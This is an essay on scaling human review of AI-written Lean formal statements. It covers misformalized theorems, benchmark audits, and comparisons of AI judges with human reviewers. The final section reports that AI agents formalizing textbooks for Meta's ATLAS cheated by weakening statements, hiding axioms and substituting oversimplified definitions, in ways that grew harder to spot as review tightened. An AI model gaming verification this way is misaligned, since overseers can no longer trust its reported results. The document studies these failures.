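# Whether human review of formal statements can scale as AI writes most of them

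## What a proof checker confirms and what a reader must still check

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematics in a formal language so exact that a machine can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians have used such programs for decades, including to check proofs of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. The most popular among mathematicians today is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Human experts review additions to its main mathematical library, Mathlib. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the library contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, written by more than 700 people.

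Until recently, people wrote formal mathematics by hand. AI systems now write much of it through autoformalization, which translates an ordinary paper or textbook into Lean. When a company announces that Lean has checked its theorem, Lean has confirmed that a proof establishes a certain formal statement. Someone must still check by other means whether that statement says what the mathematicians meant. Formal statements now arrive by the thousand and few people can read them expertly, so it matters a good deal how much of this work can be automated.

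### What the kernel checks

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. Here is a short statement, adapted from Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*:

```
theorem mean_ineq (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) : √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2
```

The first bracket introduces two real numbers. The next two state the assumptions, labeled `hx` and `hy`, that neither number is negative. The conclusion, after the last colon, is that the square root of the product is at most half the sum. The proof would follow and could be any length. A small change can make the statement false. Without the two assumptions, for example, x = y = −1 would give 1 ≤ −1.

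The part of Lean that checks proofs is the kernel, a program of perhaps a couple of thousand lines according to the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The language model that guessed the proof and the search software that steered it can be full of mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel goes through the finished proof again, step by step. This is why a person can skip the proof. Any valid route to the conclusion will do, however ugly. (The kernel is software too, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of a bug that let a malicious program pass off a proof of anything at all.)

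A reader must still check the formal statement, because the kernel receives only the Lean text and cannot compare it with the sentence in the paper. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks, from the blue check marks in the editor to a tool called Comparator, all of which presuppose that the formal statement is the right one. The manual still lists human error in the statement as a risk after the strictest check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) attributes the problem to the order of work, since the kernel acts at a single point, and by then someone may already have dropped an assumption or written natural numbers where the original problem meant integers.

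A statement here includes every definition it uses. The square root and the ≤ sign above come from Mathlib, so a reader can trust them. If an AI system has written new definitions, the reader has to understand those too, and they can be far longer than the theorem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, misstated

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that begins with `∀ a b c n : ℕ`, "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n", and continues `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`. This statement is false, although it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0.

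A false statement is in one respect the mildest kind of error, because it has no valid proof. An AI system that tries to prove Buzzard's version will fail, which is a warning. But a false statement can still do damage. A system could disprove it using the three zeros, and someone could announce a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Or a later theorem could assume the false statement, which would make anything provable.

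A statement that is too weak gives no such warning, because it can still be proved. Suppose someone repairs Buzzard's version by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but also writes n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3. The result is true, but it covers only one case of the theorem, which Fermat himself could prove. In the extreme case, the statement is what logicians call vacuous, meaning that its assumptions can never all hold. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example by taking the fact that every prime above 2 is odd and replacing "above 2" with "equal to 4". The kernel accepts a one-line proof of the new statement because no prime equals 4.

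A formal statement can also be true and substantial but differ in meaning from the sentence it was supposed to formalize. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a crude example in which a system is asked to formalize "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and instead formalizes "there are infinitely many primes". Lean accepts this. Few readers would miss that error, but even a careful reader could miss the one in another of their examples. Let n be the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, let r = 1/(n + 1), and consider the claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so r does not exist either. But Lean gives its functions a value everywhere, and by convention the "least element" of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and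 r to be 1, and accepts a proof of the claim as a theorem about the number 1, even though the r in the original sentence does not exist.

Statement review is meant to catch these problems. The auditors in *M2F* (2026), a project that formalizes textbooks and papers, compare each Lean statement with its source passage. They check the order of "for all" and "there exists", the side conditions, the strength of the conclusion, and whether any assumption has been added or dropped. They count the formal statement as faithful when they judge that it has the same mathematical content as the passage.

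In February 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that Lean, used correctly, can give extremely high confidence in a proof, but that an AI-written "Lean certificate" can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" without supervision from a Lean expert. The organizers of a challenge with ten research problems were about to publish their solutions, and many AI-written proofs seemed likely to follow. Such a proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three, or rely on malicious metaprogramming, meaning code that interferes with how Lean itself works. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets the proof through on a technicality, a particular risk when AI wrote the statement too. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a proof uses, but none that checks whether the statement matches what its author meant.

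### More formal mathematics than anyone reads

When people wrote formal proofs themselves, reviewing the statements took little extra effort, because anyone who spent months proving a theorem had usually thought hard about what it meant. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, for example, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines by Hales's account, so the people who wrote it would have examined the statement.

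Hales describes AI formalization growing rapidly over about a year. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. He calls it a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 J. Urban reported 130,000 lines of topology in two weeks, covering large parts of a standard textbook in a proof assistant other than Lean. At the Kepler project's pace, that would take about five work-years, though line counts in different systems are only roughly comparable. In March Math Inc. formalized the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000. In May a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks. By September, when Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, output had reached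 13 million lines in 11 days, and a new project was inviting mathematicians to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be 400,000 times the size of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib.

Those figures overstate how much a reviewer must read, because most of the lines are proof. The reviewer has to check the statement and its new definitions, which can be very short for a single famous theorem. Within days of the prime number theorem announcement, Jason Rute (2025) noted in *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, that the statement used just one definition from outside Mathlib. He wrote that a reader should not have to go through every lemma, because proof assistants exist to spare people that work. To check a definition, he suggested tracing the definitions it depends on back to ones that many theorems already use, or proving small test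 theorems that pin it down, and an AI system could prove these.

Rute was less comfortable about the projects that would follow. The prime number theorem was a century old, and nobody would have doubted it if the formal version had turned out wrong. He warned that "human review will be a bottleneck" as such projects became common. A textbook is harder to review because it has no single main theorem, and a mistake in an early definition spoils whatever uses it. Training AI provers requires even more statements. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture, reports that one prover's developers had 1.64 million competition-style problems translated into Lean, far more than any team of experts could read one by one.

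### Two positions and three questions

One response to the bottleneck is to automate the review, on the view that automated checks of faithfulness will suffice once there are enough of them and they fail in different ways. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a series of such checks. An AI judge (a language model) compares the Lean statement with the original and assesses whether it is faithful. Another check translates the Lean back into ordinary language for comparison. A numerical check and a test for vacuous proofs follow, and a theorem that passes is automatically tagged "verified". The paper concedes that no single check establishes faithfulness. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) provides evidence that automated acceptance can be reliable, since human reviewers found that statements passing an automated criterion were almost always faithful. But those statements came from benchmark problems,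 which seldom need long chains of new definitions.

The opposing position is that some human judgment of intent cannot be removed. *M2F* gives a practical reason. AI reviewers may help sort statements, but only a human expert's audit counts as the test of faithfulness, because a reviewing model can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statements. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) goes much further, holding that definitions become right only through long human argument. Its example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside, and it took about a century of dispute to settle what "polyhedron" should mean. The example is good but less one-sided than the paper suggests,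 because a computer could find the picture frame. Judgment was needed to decide whether to exclude it or change the formula.

Bastounis and colleagues support the same side with a mathematical argument. Whether a phrase such as "the least n with this property" refers to anything can depend on whether certain equations have solutions. They show that no program can settle every such case, even with an oracle for the halting problem (the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in general). This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people have no general method for those cases either, and the result gives little indication of how often they arise in ordinary mathematics.

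Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one.

A reader must still check whether the formal text matches the informal text. Buzzard's Fermat example fails this check, and a competent reader can see the mismatch by comparing the two. Most of the automated checks address this question. Buzzard observes in his post on Xena that a person who knows Lean usually finds it easy to answer, except where the definitions run to thousands of lines.

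A reader must also check that the informal text matches what its writer intended, because even a perfect translation preserves a mistake in the text. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent at Google DeepMind on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 candidate answers that people could grade as right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, and only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The answers were in ordinary prose, so Lean had no part in the failure. Better information would have prevented much of it, because the agent did not have the database's conventions and often picked another legitimate reading of a technical term. In Problem 75, however, Erdős's own wording was flawed. The database had copied the problem accurately from his paper, and the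 agent solved it correctly as written. The team learned of the flaw only after consulting outside experts.

Someone who reads neither Lean nor the relevant mathematics has to take another's word that a formal statement is right. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". The authority for the proof is a program that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun. The authority for the statement depends on the project and may be a named mathematician, a Lean expert who may not know the field, the company that announced the result, or another language model.

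## How well people and AI judges detect wrong statements

Researchers usually score an AI judge by how often it agrees with people. That score means little unless people review statements well, and audits of Lean benchmarks (fixed problem sets for testing AI systems) suggest that people miss many errors.

### Errors that people let through

ProofNet is a widely used benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, each with a formal statement. Its creators wrote the statements in Lean 3, an older version of the language, and others converted them to the current Lean 4. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) checked two of these conversions and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%. The conversions had changed little, so many of the mistakes were probably in the original statements.

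Poiroux and colleagues checked the benchmark three times. Each time, they read every statement, ran an AI prover and studied its proofs, and used programs to search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. They used the prover to catch flaws they had missed while reading, because a suspiciously easy proof can mean that the statement is flawed. A prover does not need to detect the flaw to find such a proof.

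The problem goes beyond ProofNet's conversions. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) compares a human expert with AI judges on statements that are hard to formalize, and reports that the reference versions also contain every kind of error it checked for. The paper acknowledges that the expert's verdicts may be partly subjective, because people can disagree about how much each kind of flaw should count.

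### What a program finds and what takes a reader

Programs can detect some errors without understanding the problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a set of programs that do this. Run on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, they produced 4,833 findings. The same problem can appear in several versions, and most findings are only warnings, so this is not a count of errors. A typical warning means that a program found a risky operation and could not prove it safe, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. Only 398 findings came with a certificate that Lean can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. Of these, 199 concern the use of axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

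The Lean version of one problem in the FormalMath benchmark contains the kind of error that programs are good at finding. In the original problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and the task is to find how the two sets are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. M has the same numbers except 1, so M lies inside N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which Lean defines any subtraction that would go below zero as 0. Lean therefore evaluates `b^2 - 4 * b + 5` as 5 when b is 1, 2 or 3. This removes 1 and 2 from N, so N now lies inside M, and the formal statement that M lies inside N is false. A program can flag this error without analysing the two sets, by looking for every subtraction of natural numbers that it cannot prove stays at or above zero.

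Some errors can't be detected from the Lean text alone. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and also asks when equality holds. Several versions of the miniF2F benchmark state only the inequality. That statement is true and involves no risky operation, so a program that reads only the Lean text won't flag it. Someone has to compare it with the original problem to notice that the question about equality is missing.

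An AI model can make that comparison too, but in this audit it raised too many false alarms. GPT-5.2 checked 92 problems with known errors for each of six kinds of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person would have to sort through about four alarms to find each real one. The test may be a little harsh, since an alarm could count as false when the statement was wrong in some other way.

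The human auditors also made a mistake. Their leading example of a missing assumption is an exercise about a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to another space. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only at zero and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* wrongly describes this assumption as essential to the result. Every subspace of a vector space has a complement if we accept the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the exercise. A strict reviewer could still call it unfaithful because it drops a condition in the text.

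### Two AI judges and four human reviewers

*Beyond Compilation* compares AI judges with human reviewers in more detail. It uses entries from four open textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. The first version, from June 2026, used 400 entries. An AI agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote statements that compiled (Lean accepted them as well-formed) for 89.5% of the entries, and the AI judges accepted 60.5% as faithful. A revision in October reduced the set to 227 statements and had similar results, with 87.2% compiling and the judges accepting 57.7%.

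The two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each see the original sentence and the Lean text and give a grade from 0 to 10. They are instructed to give 10 for a full match, 9 for a tiny mismatch, and 7 or 8 for a statement that is noticeably too strong or too weak. A statement passes only if it compiles and both grades are at least 9. In the October version, 198 of the agent's statements compiled, of which 131 passed and 67 failed.

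Much of that gap appeared when the agent could read Lean's error messages. Without tools, GPT-5.2 got 54 statements to compile, and 45 of them passed. When it could read the messages and try again, 203 compiled but only 127 passed. The messages help a model get a statement to compile, but the model can do that by changing the statement's meaning.

Four people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science, two of whom had co-written the paper, then graded statements on the same scale, with the same pass mark of 9. One reviewer read 70 of the agent's statements that both judges had accepted and found 67 faithful (95.7%). The other three read all 67 that the judges had rejected, and a majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. These three also read 59 statements from a different AI system, Aristotle, and their majority verdict matched the judges' on 54 (91.5%). So on textbook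 material, people rarely overturned an acceptance, but they overturned about one in five of the agent's rejections.

The judges can catch subtle mistakes. One source theorem describes when a complex analytic function g has a logarithm. The function must never be zero, and it must turn every loop into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's Lean version required only that, for every loop, there exist *some* path that can shrink to a point. A path that stays at one point always meets this requirement, so the second condition had no effect, and the Lean statement claimed that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. This is false for g(z) = z on the plane without its origin. Both judges gave the statement a 4, and the three reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3.

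### How much the reviewers disagreed

The human verdicts in these comparisons are mostly majority votes, which hide a lot of disagreement. Of the 67 statements that the judges had rejected, one reviewer passed 22 and another passed 18. The third graded 62 and passed only 8. The reviewer who passed 22 was the strictest of the three on Aristotle's statements, so that person wasn't simply lenient. On 69 rejected statements from the two systems, pairs of reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time. Their agreement was 0.12 to 0.27 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. These were difficult cases, since an AI judge had already objected to every one.

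Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. One exercise states that every matrix group, meaning a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The three reviewers gave the Lean version 10, 5 and 2. The low grades were right, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption in the Lean statement but does not contain the identity. One of the two AI judges, Gemini, also gave this statement a 10.

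Other disagreements did not involve a mistake. An algebra exercise asks the reader to show that the map sending x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. In Lean, the object that represents this map is a homomorphism by construction, so the formal statement claims only that it is injective. Both judges gave the statement a 10, and the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. They disagreed over whether a property counts as stated when the object's type already guarantees it.

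The human grades were also not fully independent of AI. The reviewer who reported using no AI help agreed with the AI judges on 74% of Aristotle's statements, while the two who reported a little help agreed on 88% and 95%. Some of the agreement between people and judges may come from that help, but those two reviewers were also the two authors, and three people are too few to separate the possible causes.

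This gives some support to automating the review, because if trained people agree only about 70% of the time on hard cases, an AI reviewer that agrees with them as often is no worse than another person. The October version tested this with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, classified each of the 69 rejected statements, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its classifications. When two human reviewers agreed, the AI review matched them 84% to 91% of the time, while the third human matched them 77% to 84% of the time. The AI review still missed 10 of the 57 errors that the human majority had found.

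Agreement with people cannot show that an AI reviewer is *better* than they are, because every error that it finds and they miss counts against it. Lean can sometimes settle these disagreements. The AI review objected to four statements that the human majority had accepted, and checks in Lean confirmed two of the objections. One statement was missing the assumption a ≤ b, without which it was false. The other required an equivalence that no group could satisfy. In such cases, a reader who distrusts the model can rerun the check.

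Both judges and two of the three reviewers also accepted a Lean theorem that covers fewer series than its source. The source theorem assumes only that an infinite series converges. The Lean version used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires the series to have the same sum in every order, a condition equivalent to absolute convergence. A later check in Lean exposed the mismatch. This is an example of correlated errors, where reviewers tend to misjudge the same statements. Adding more reviewers then helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

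### Longer statements

Textbook exercises are short and rarely need new definitions. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 178 theorems, from postgraduate to research level, whose reference versions use an average of 4.5 supporting declarations each. Six AI set-ups produced 242 statements that compiled, and two mathematicians read them and judged only 43 faithful. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4) then voted three times each on every statement, for about $480 in total.

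The reported rates imply that the models approved 17 statements, of which the mathematicians accepted 4. Someone who rejected every statement unread would have agreed with the mathematicians 82% of the time, against 78.5% for the models. On the shorter statements of ProofNet, 86.5% of the same models' approvals were correct, partly because most of the ProofNet statements were right and most of the longer ones were wrong. That difference does not explain why the models recognized 89% of the faithful statements in ProofNet but only 9% of those among the longer, harder statements. The confidence that *Beyond Compilation* supports in an accepted textbook exercise therefore does not extend to research mathematics.

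Han and colleagues propose a different method, in which experts work on a theorem once and that work is reused to check new formalizations. People first settle on a correct formal statement of the theorem. A language model breaks it into smaller consequences, Lean checks that these together are equivalent to the original statement, and experts review the result. If the theorem says that A implies both B and C, the smaller statements could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A new formalization passes only if it implies each of the smaller statements and they together imply it. A version that omits C fails because it doesn't imply "A implies C", and a version that adds an extra claim fails because the smaller statements don't imply that claim.

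These tests agreed with the mathematicians on 98.8% of the 242 statements. They accepted no unfaithful statement and wrongly rejected three faithful ones. Preparing them took about 10 minutes per theorem on average. But the tests depend on a correct formal statement that people have already reviewed, so they save work when many systems attempt the same theorem, as in a benchmark. They offer little help with a new theorem that someone formalizes once. The reviewed statement can also be wrong, and Han and colleagues had to withdraw one topology problem for that reason.

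Testing by implication also has a logical problem, because any two provable statements imply each other. One can ignore the first and prove the second directly. By that standard, 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. The tests mostly avoid this problem because the proofs connecting the statements are short, and about three quarters of them take a single step. But someone still has to decide how long such a proof can be before the two statements no longer count as the same.

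### What should count as faithful

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, count a formal statement as faithful only if it restates the text, with no differences beyond conversions that a reader sees at a glance. To apply this rule, their system, Fyan, uses a language model to break the source sentence into its objects, assumptions and conclusions, and to quote the words behind each. A program breaks up the Lean statement in the same way. The model then pairs the pieces and records how each pair differs. Ordinary code, not the model, sets the final grade to that of the worst pair. If the Lean statement drops an assumption, that assumption in the source is left unpaired.

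In one case from the team's development work, the source gives 70 as the sum of the first five terms of an arithmetic series. The Lean text contains `∑ k in range 5, a + k * d = 70`, which looks right, but Lean applies the sum only to `a`. The condition therefore becomes 5a + kd = 70, where k is an unrelated number outside the sum. A one-shot AI judge, which reads both versions and answers in a single step, accepted the Lean version. The audit rejected it and identified the faulty assumption.

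Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods, using the same model for both, on 300 statements from ConsistencyCheck. This is a collection of ProofNet and miniF2F statements that experts had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. The sample contained 150 of each. They then reviewed all 300 labels under their own rule. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the statements first, without seeing the old labels or either method's verdict, and the authors confirmed every classification. They changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none in the other direction. The change reversed the comparison:

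| | One-shot judge | Structured audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Original labels** | | |
| Inconsistent statements missed | 27 of 150 | 19 of 150 |
| Consistent statements rejected | 8 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| **Revised labels** | | |
| Inconsistent statements missed | 75 of 206 | 46 of 206 |
| Consistent statements rejected | 0 of 94 | 10 of 94 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 75.0% | 81.3% |

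The 56 changes affected more than a third of the statements that the experts had passed, but only 8 of the changed statements were not equivalent to their sources. These clear mistakes make up about 5% of the statements passed. One of them concerns two permutations that move no element in common. The Lean version required every element to be moved by exactly one of the permutations, which contradicted another assumption and made the theorem vacuous. Most of the other 48 changes reflect a stricter rule. Of these statements, 12 depended on a reading or assumption that the text does not state. The remaining 36 were equivalent to their sources, but showing this took an argument that Zhao and colleagues considered too long to count as obvious.

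No labels changed from inconsistent to consistent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Under a stricter rule, such a change could happen only if the experts had been plainly wrong to reject the statement. The audit also had an advantage under the revised labels because its grading included the same rule. The one-shot judge had received similar instructions in a single sentence but still accepted 48 of the 56.

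Whether the strict rule is right depends on what a reader wants. One exercise says that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds that the space is finite-dimensional, which the textbook assumes throughout. The experts and the one-shot judge accepted it, but the audit rejected it because the exercise does not mention dimension. A similar exercise says that a normal operator is self-adjoint exactly when all its eigenvalues are real, which can fail in infinite dimensions. A translation that followed only the exercise's wording would be false, and the textbook's author meant the version with the added assumption. In these cases the strict rule favors the wording over the intended meaning. The rule makes more sense for a library that later proofs will build on, because a false alarm there leads to one more attempt, while a wrong statement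 can spread to those proofs.

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to handle formal statements whose equivalence to the original depends on an argument. The system can keep such a statement if someone proves in Lean that it implies a more literal version. Lean can check that proof, so reviewers don't have to agree on how obvious the argument is, but someone still has to review the literal version.

Under the revised labels, the audit missed 46 inconsistent statements. Each time, the model had detected a difference but recorded it as one of the permitted conversions. Another failure involved an exercise about ideals in the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices. The textbook means two-sided ideals, but Mathlib's `Ideal` means a left ideal when multiplication is not commutative, and the claimed result is false for left ideals. The model had already retrieved the Mathlib definition, but the procedure did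 not require it to compare that definition with the textbook's, and the audit accepted the statement.

The audit also costs about 20 times as much as a one-shot judgment, and its advantage in the table depends partly on how its failures were counted. In 10 cases the audit failed to produce a valid record, which counted as a rejection. If those had counted as acceptances, the audit would have caught 124 of the 150 inconsistent statements under the original labels, compared with 123 for the one-shot judge.

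### Newer models and an older judge

The October version of *Beyond Compilation* also covers two models from late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each translated the same 227 textbook statements in a single attempt without tools. Lean accepted 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own single attempts earlier. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

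GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the newer models' statements that compiled. The AI review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found a real translation error in only 4 of them. It attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defects in the source statements, and 7 to both. These counts call for caution because Opus was reviewing some of its own work, but there is also evidence of GPT-5.2's errors that does not depend on the reviewers. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 graded the two models' versions of a statement differently although Lean proved them equivalent. In another, it gave one version a 10 and an essentially identical one a 2.

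When a system makes fewer errors, a larger share of a judge's rejections are false alarms, even if the judge is as accurate as before. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of correct ones, about 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only about 8% are when 1% of the statements are wrong. An AI judge that was useful for sorting the output of 2025 models can therefore waste a lot of a reviewer's time on the output of later, more accurate models.

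The errors that remain can be hard to see. In the clearest of the four, Opus was formalizing a theorem that counts the commutative groups of each finite size. Its Lean statement was meant to count the essentially different group structures on a set of n elements. But when Lean compared two structures, it used the standard multiplication on that set instead of each structure's own. All the structures therefore looked the same, and the count was always 1, although there are two commutative groups of size 4. GPT-5.2 rejected this statement. The reviewers did not examine the 189 statements from each model that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the number of similar errors among them is unknown.

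## Formalizing whole textbooks, with and without a person reading every statement

In 2026 several teams used AI systems to formalize whole textbooks or large parts of them. Some had mathematicians read every theorem, while others left nearly all of that reading to AI judges.

### A mathematician reads every theorem

The February 2026 version of *M2F* covers 479 pages, most of them from textbooks on real and convex analysis. A language model wrote the statements first, with a placeholder for each proof, and revised them until Lean accepted the whole project. A human expert then compared 875 theorems and lemmas with their source passages. After this review, the system filled in the proofs but could no longer change the statements. The order matters because a system that can still edit a statement can make a hard theorem easier to prove by weakening it.

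The expert's checklist of assumptions and conclusions also covers any "for all" left implicit in the prose and any assumption built into the types of the Lean variables. Every statement passed without edits. That is surprising, because people found errors in more than a quarter of an AI agent's textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation*. The early runs have no record of the verdict on each statement, so nobody else can see which ones were hard to judge. A later version of *M2F*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports an audit in which two experts accepted 2,023 of 2,089 statements. The other 66, about 3%, may all come from newer material, since the project had grown to seven sources by then.

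The checklist has no separate item for definitions. An expert who compares a theorem's wording with the book could miss a faulty definition in another file.

*M2F* relies on a person because of correlated errors, and the project found an example in FATE-H, a benchmark of 100 algebra problems already stated in Lean. One of the statements was inconsistent and so had no proof, but GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models had checked it and found nothing wrong. During the attempt to prove it, Lean's feedback led an expert to the contradiction. The benchmark's human creators had missed it too, so the example supports attempting proofs as much as it supports human review.

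In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) assign two mathematicians to each statement. They are formalizing the exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, a standard graduate textbook, and have finished 430 of 1,966. The first mathematician rewrites the exercise as a claim that makes sense without the book, adding any notation or assumption from the surrounding section, and then writes the Lean version or corrects one from a language model. The second compares the rewritten claim with the Lean version before the exercise enters the collection. The rewriting is useful because it separates working out what the exercise assumes from checking the Lean.

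OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote at least one Lean statement that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises. But Lee and colleagues found that checking whether the statements matched the exercises took the most labor, even though the material was standard and trained mathematicians did the checking.

AI systems helped as second readers. One exercise says that the inverse of a product a₁a₂⋯aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the person who wrote the Lean version had forgotten to reverse the order. Another exercise says that, for an odd prime p and a positive whole number n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. The AI prover Aristotle found a counterexample to the Lean version with n = 1 and p = 3. Lean evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 for natural numbers, so the exponent becomes 3⁰ = 1, and 4 leaves remainder 1 on division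 by 3. The translation had followed the book exactly, but the book should have required n to be at least 2, since otherwise the exponent is not a whole number.

### Machines settle the simple cases

*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a project that requires much less work from human experts. Its source is an online reference work from the US standards institute NIST, the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, which has 8,833 numbered equations. AI agents first write each definition once and state the equations in terms of those definitions. If an agent cannot state an equation, it must record why. The statements then go through the series of automated checks. An agent corrects simple failures, such as a wrong sign or a missing assumption, and lists the rest for human review. Other agents write the proofs and list the ones they cannot finish. AI auditors then follow written guidelines to review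 both lists, fix what they can and analyze the harder cases for an expert. Any statement they change must pass the checks again.

The numerical check works well on equations. To test Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), where Γ is the gamma function, a program computes both sides at sample values of s and compares them. Agreement shows that the Lean equation holds at those points, provided the program has linked each Lean function to the right numerical routine. This catches a wrong sign or a lost factor. But the check cannot detect when the Lean version covers fewer values of s than the source, and it can easily miss an isolated point where the equation fails. It also does not apply to definitions, limits or infinite sums.

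A different method tests for contradictory assumptions. After an agent proves a theorem, a program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the same proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other. This method found an error in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function with infinitely many zeros in the upper-right quarter of the complex plane. The source lists the zeros by increasing distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them by increasing real part. No such list exists, because whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part. Every AI judge in the comparison had accepted the Lean version.

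The project leaves some decisions to people. An expert chooses between conventions when a function has more than one standard definition, and decides what to do when the source implies a condition without stating it. People also handle misprints. Equation 20.13.5 in the NIST library gave a sum as the function θ₄ when it should have been θ₂. The committee responsible for the library confirmed this misprint and two others. At one test point the sum is about 1.598, while the printed function gives 0.397. A program can find that mismatch, but a corrected Lean statement differs from its source and can fail the comparison with it. Only a person may mark a statement that has failed a check as verified.

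On a test set of 471 statements, most of them wrong, the combined checks accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong. They also flagged 45% of the correct statements, so the method saves an expert's time only if the AI auditors can clear most of the false alarms.

A finished proof is also not enough to verify an equation. The project's agents have stated 1,326 equations and completed proofs for 1,142, but only 641 carry the "verified" tag. At least 501 equations therefore have a complete Lean proof of a statement that the project has not yet verified.

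### AI judges read 26 books

People did even less of the reading for ATLAS, Meta's library of 26 formalized textbooks, which Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*. Their involvement ranged from none to a few messages of general advice a day. The system identified 4,007 statements to formalize and counted 2,855, or 71%, as successes.

Three AI judges graded each of these statements for faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality. They could consult a program-generated map of everything the statement depended on. The map marked suspicious features such as definitions with no content and assumptions hidden inside other structures.

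The judges needed this map because the agents writing the Lean code often cheated. Some weakened statements or hid axioms deep in the project, and as review became stricter, the cheating became harder to spot. The most disruptive trick was to replace a complex object, such as a manifold (a space that looks flat at small scales), with an oversimplified definition. Later theorems about manifolds can then compile and read correctly while being about something else, which a reviewer who looks only at the theorems will not notice.

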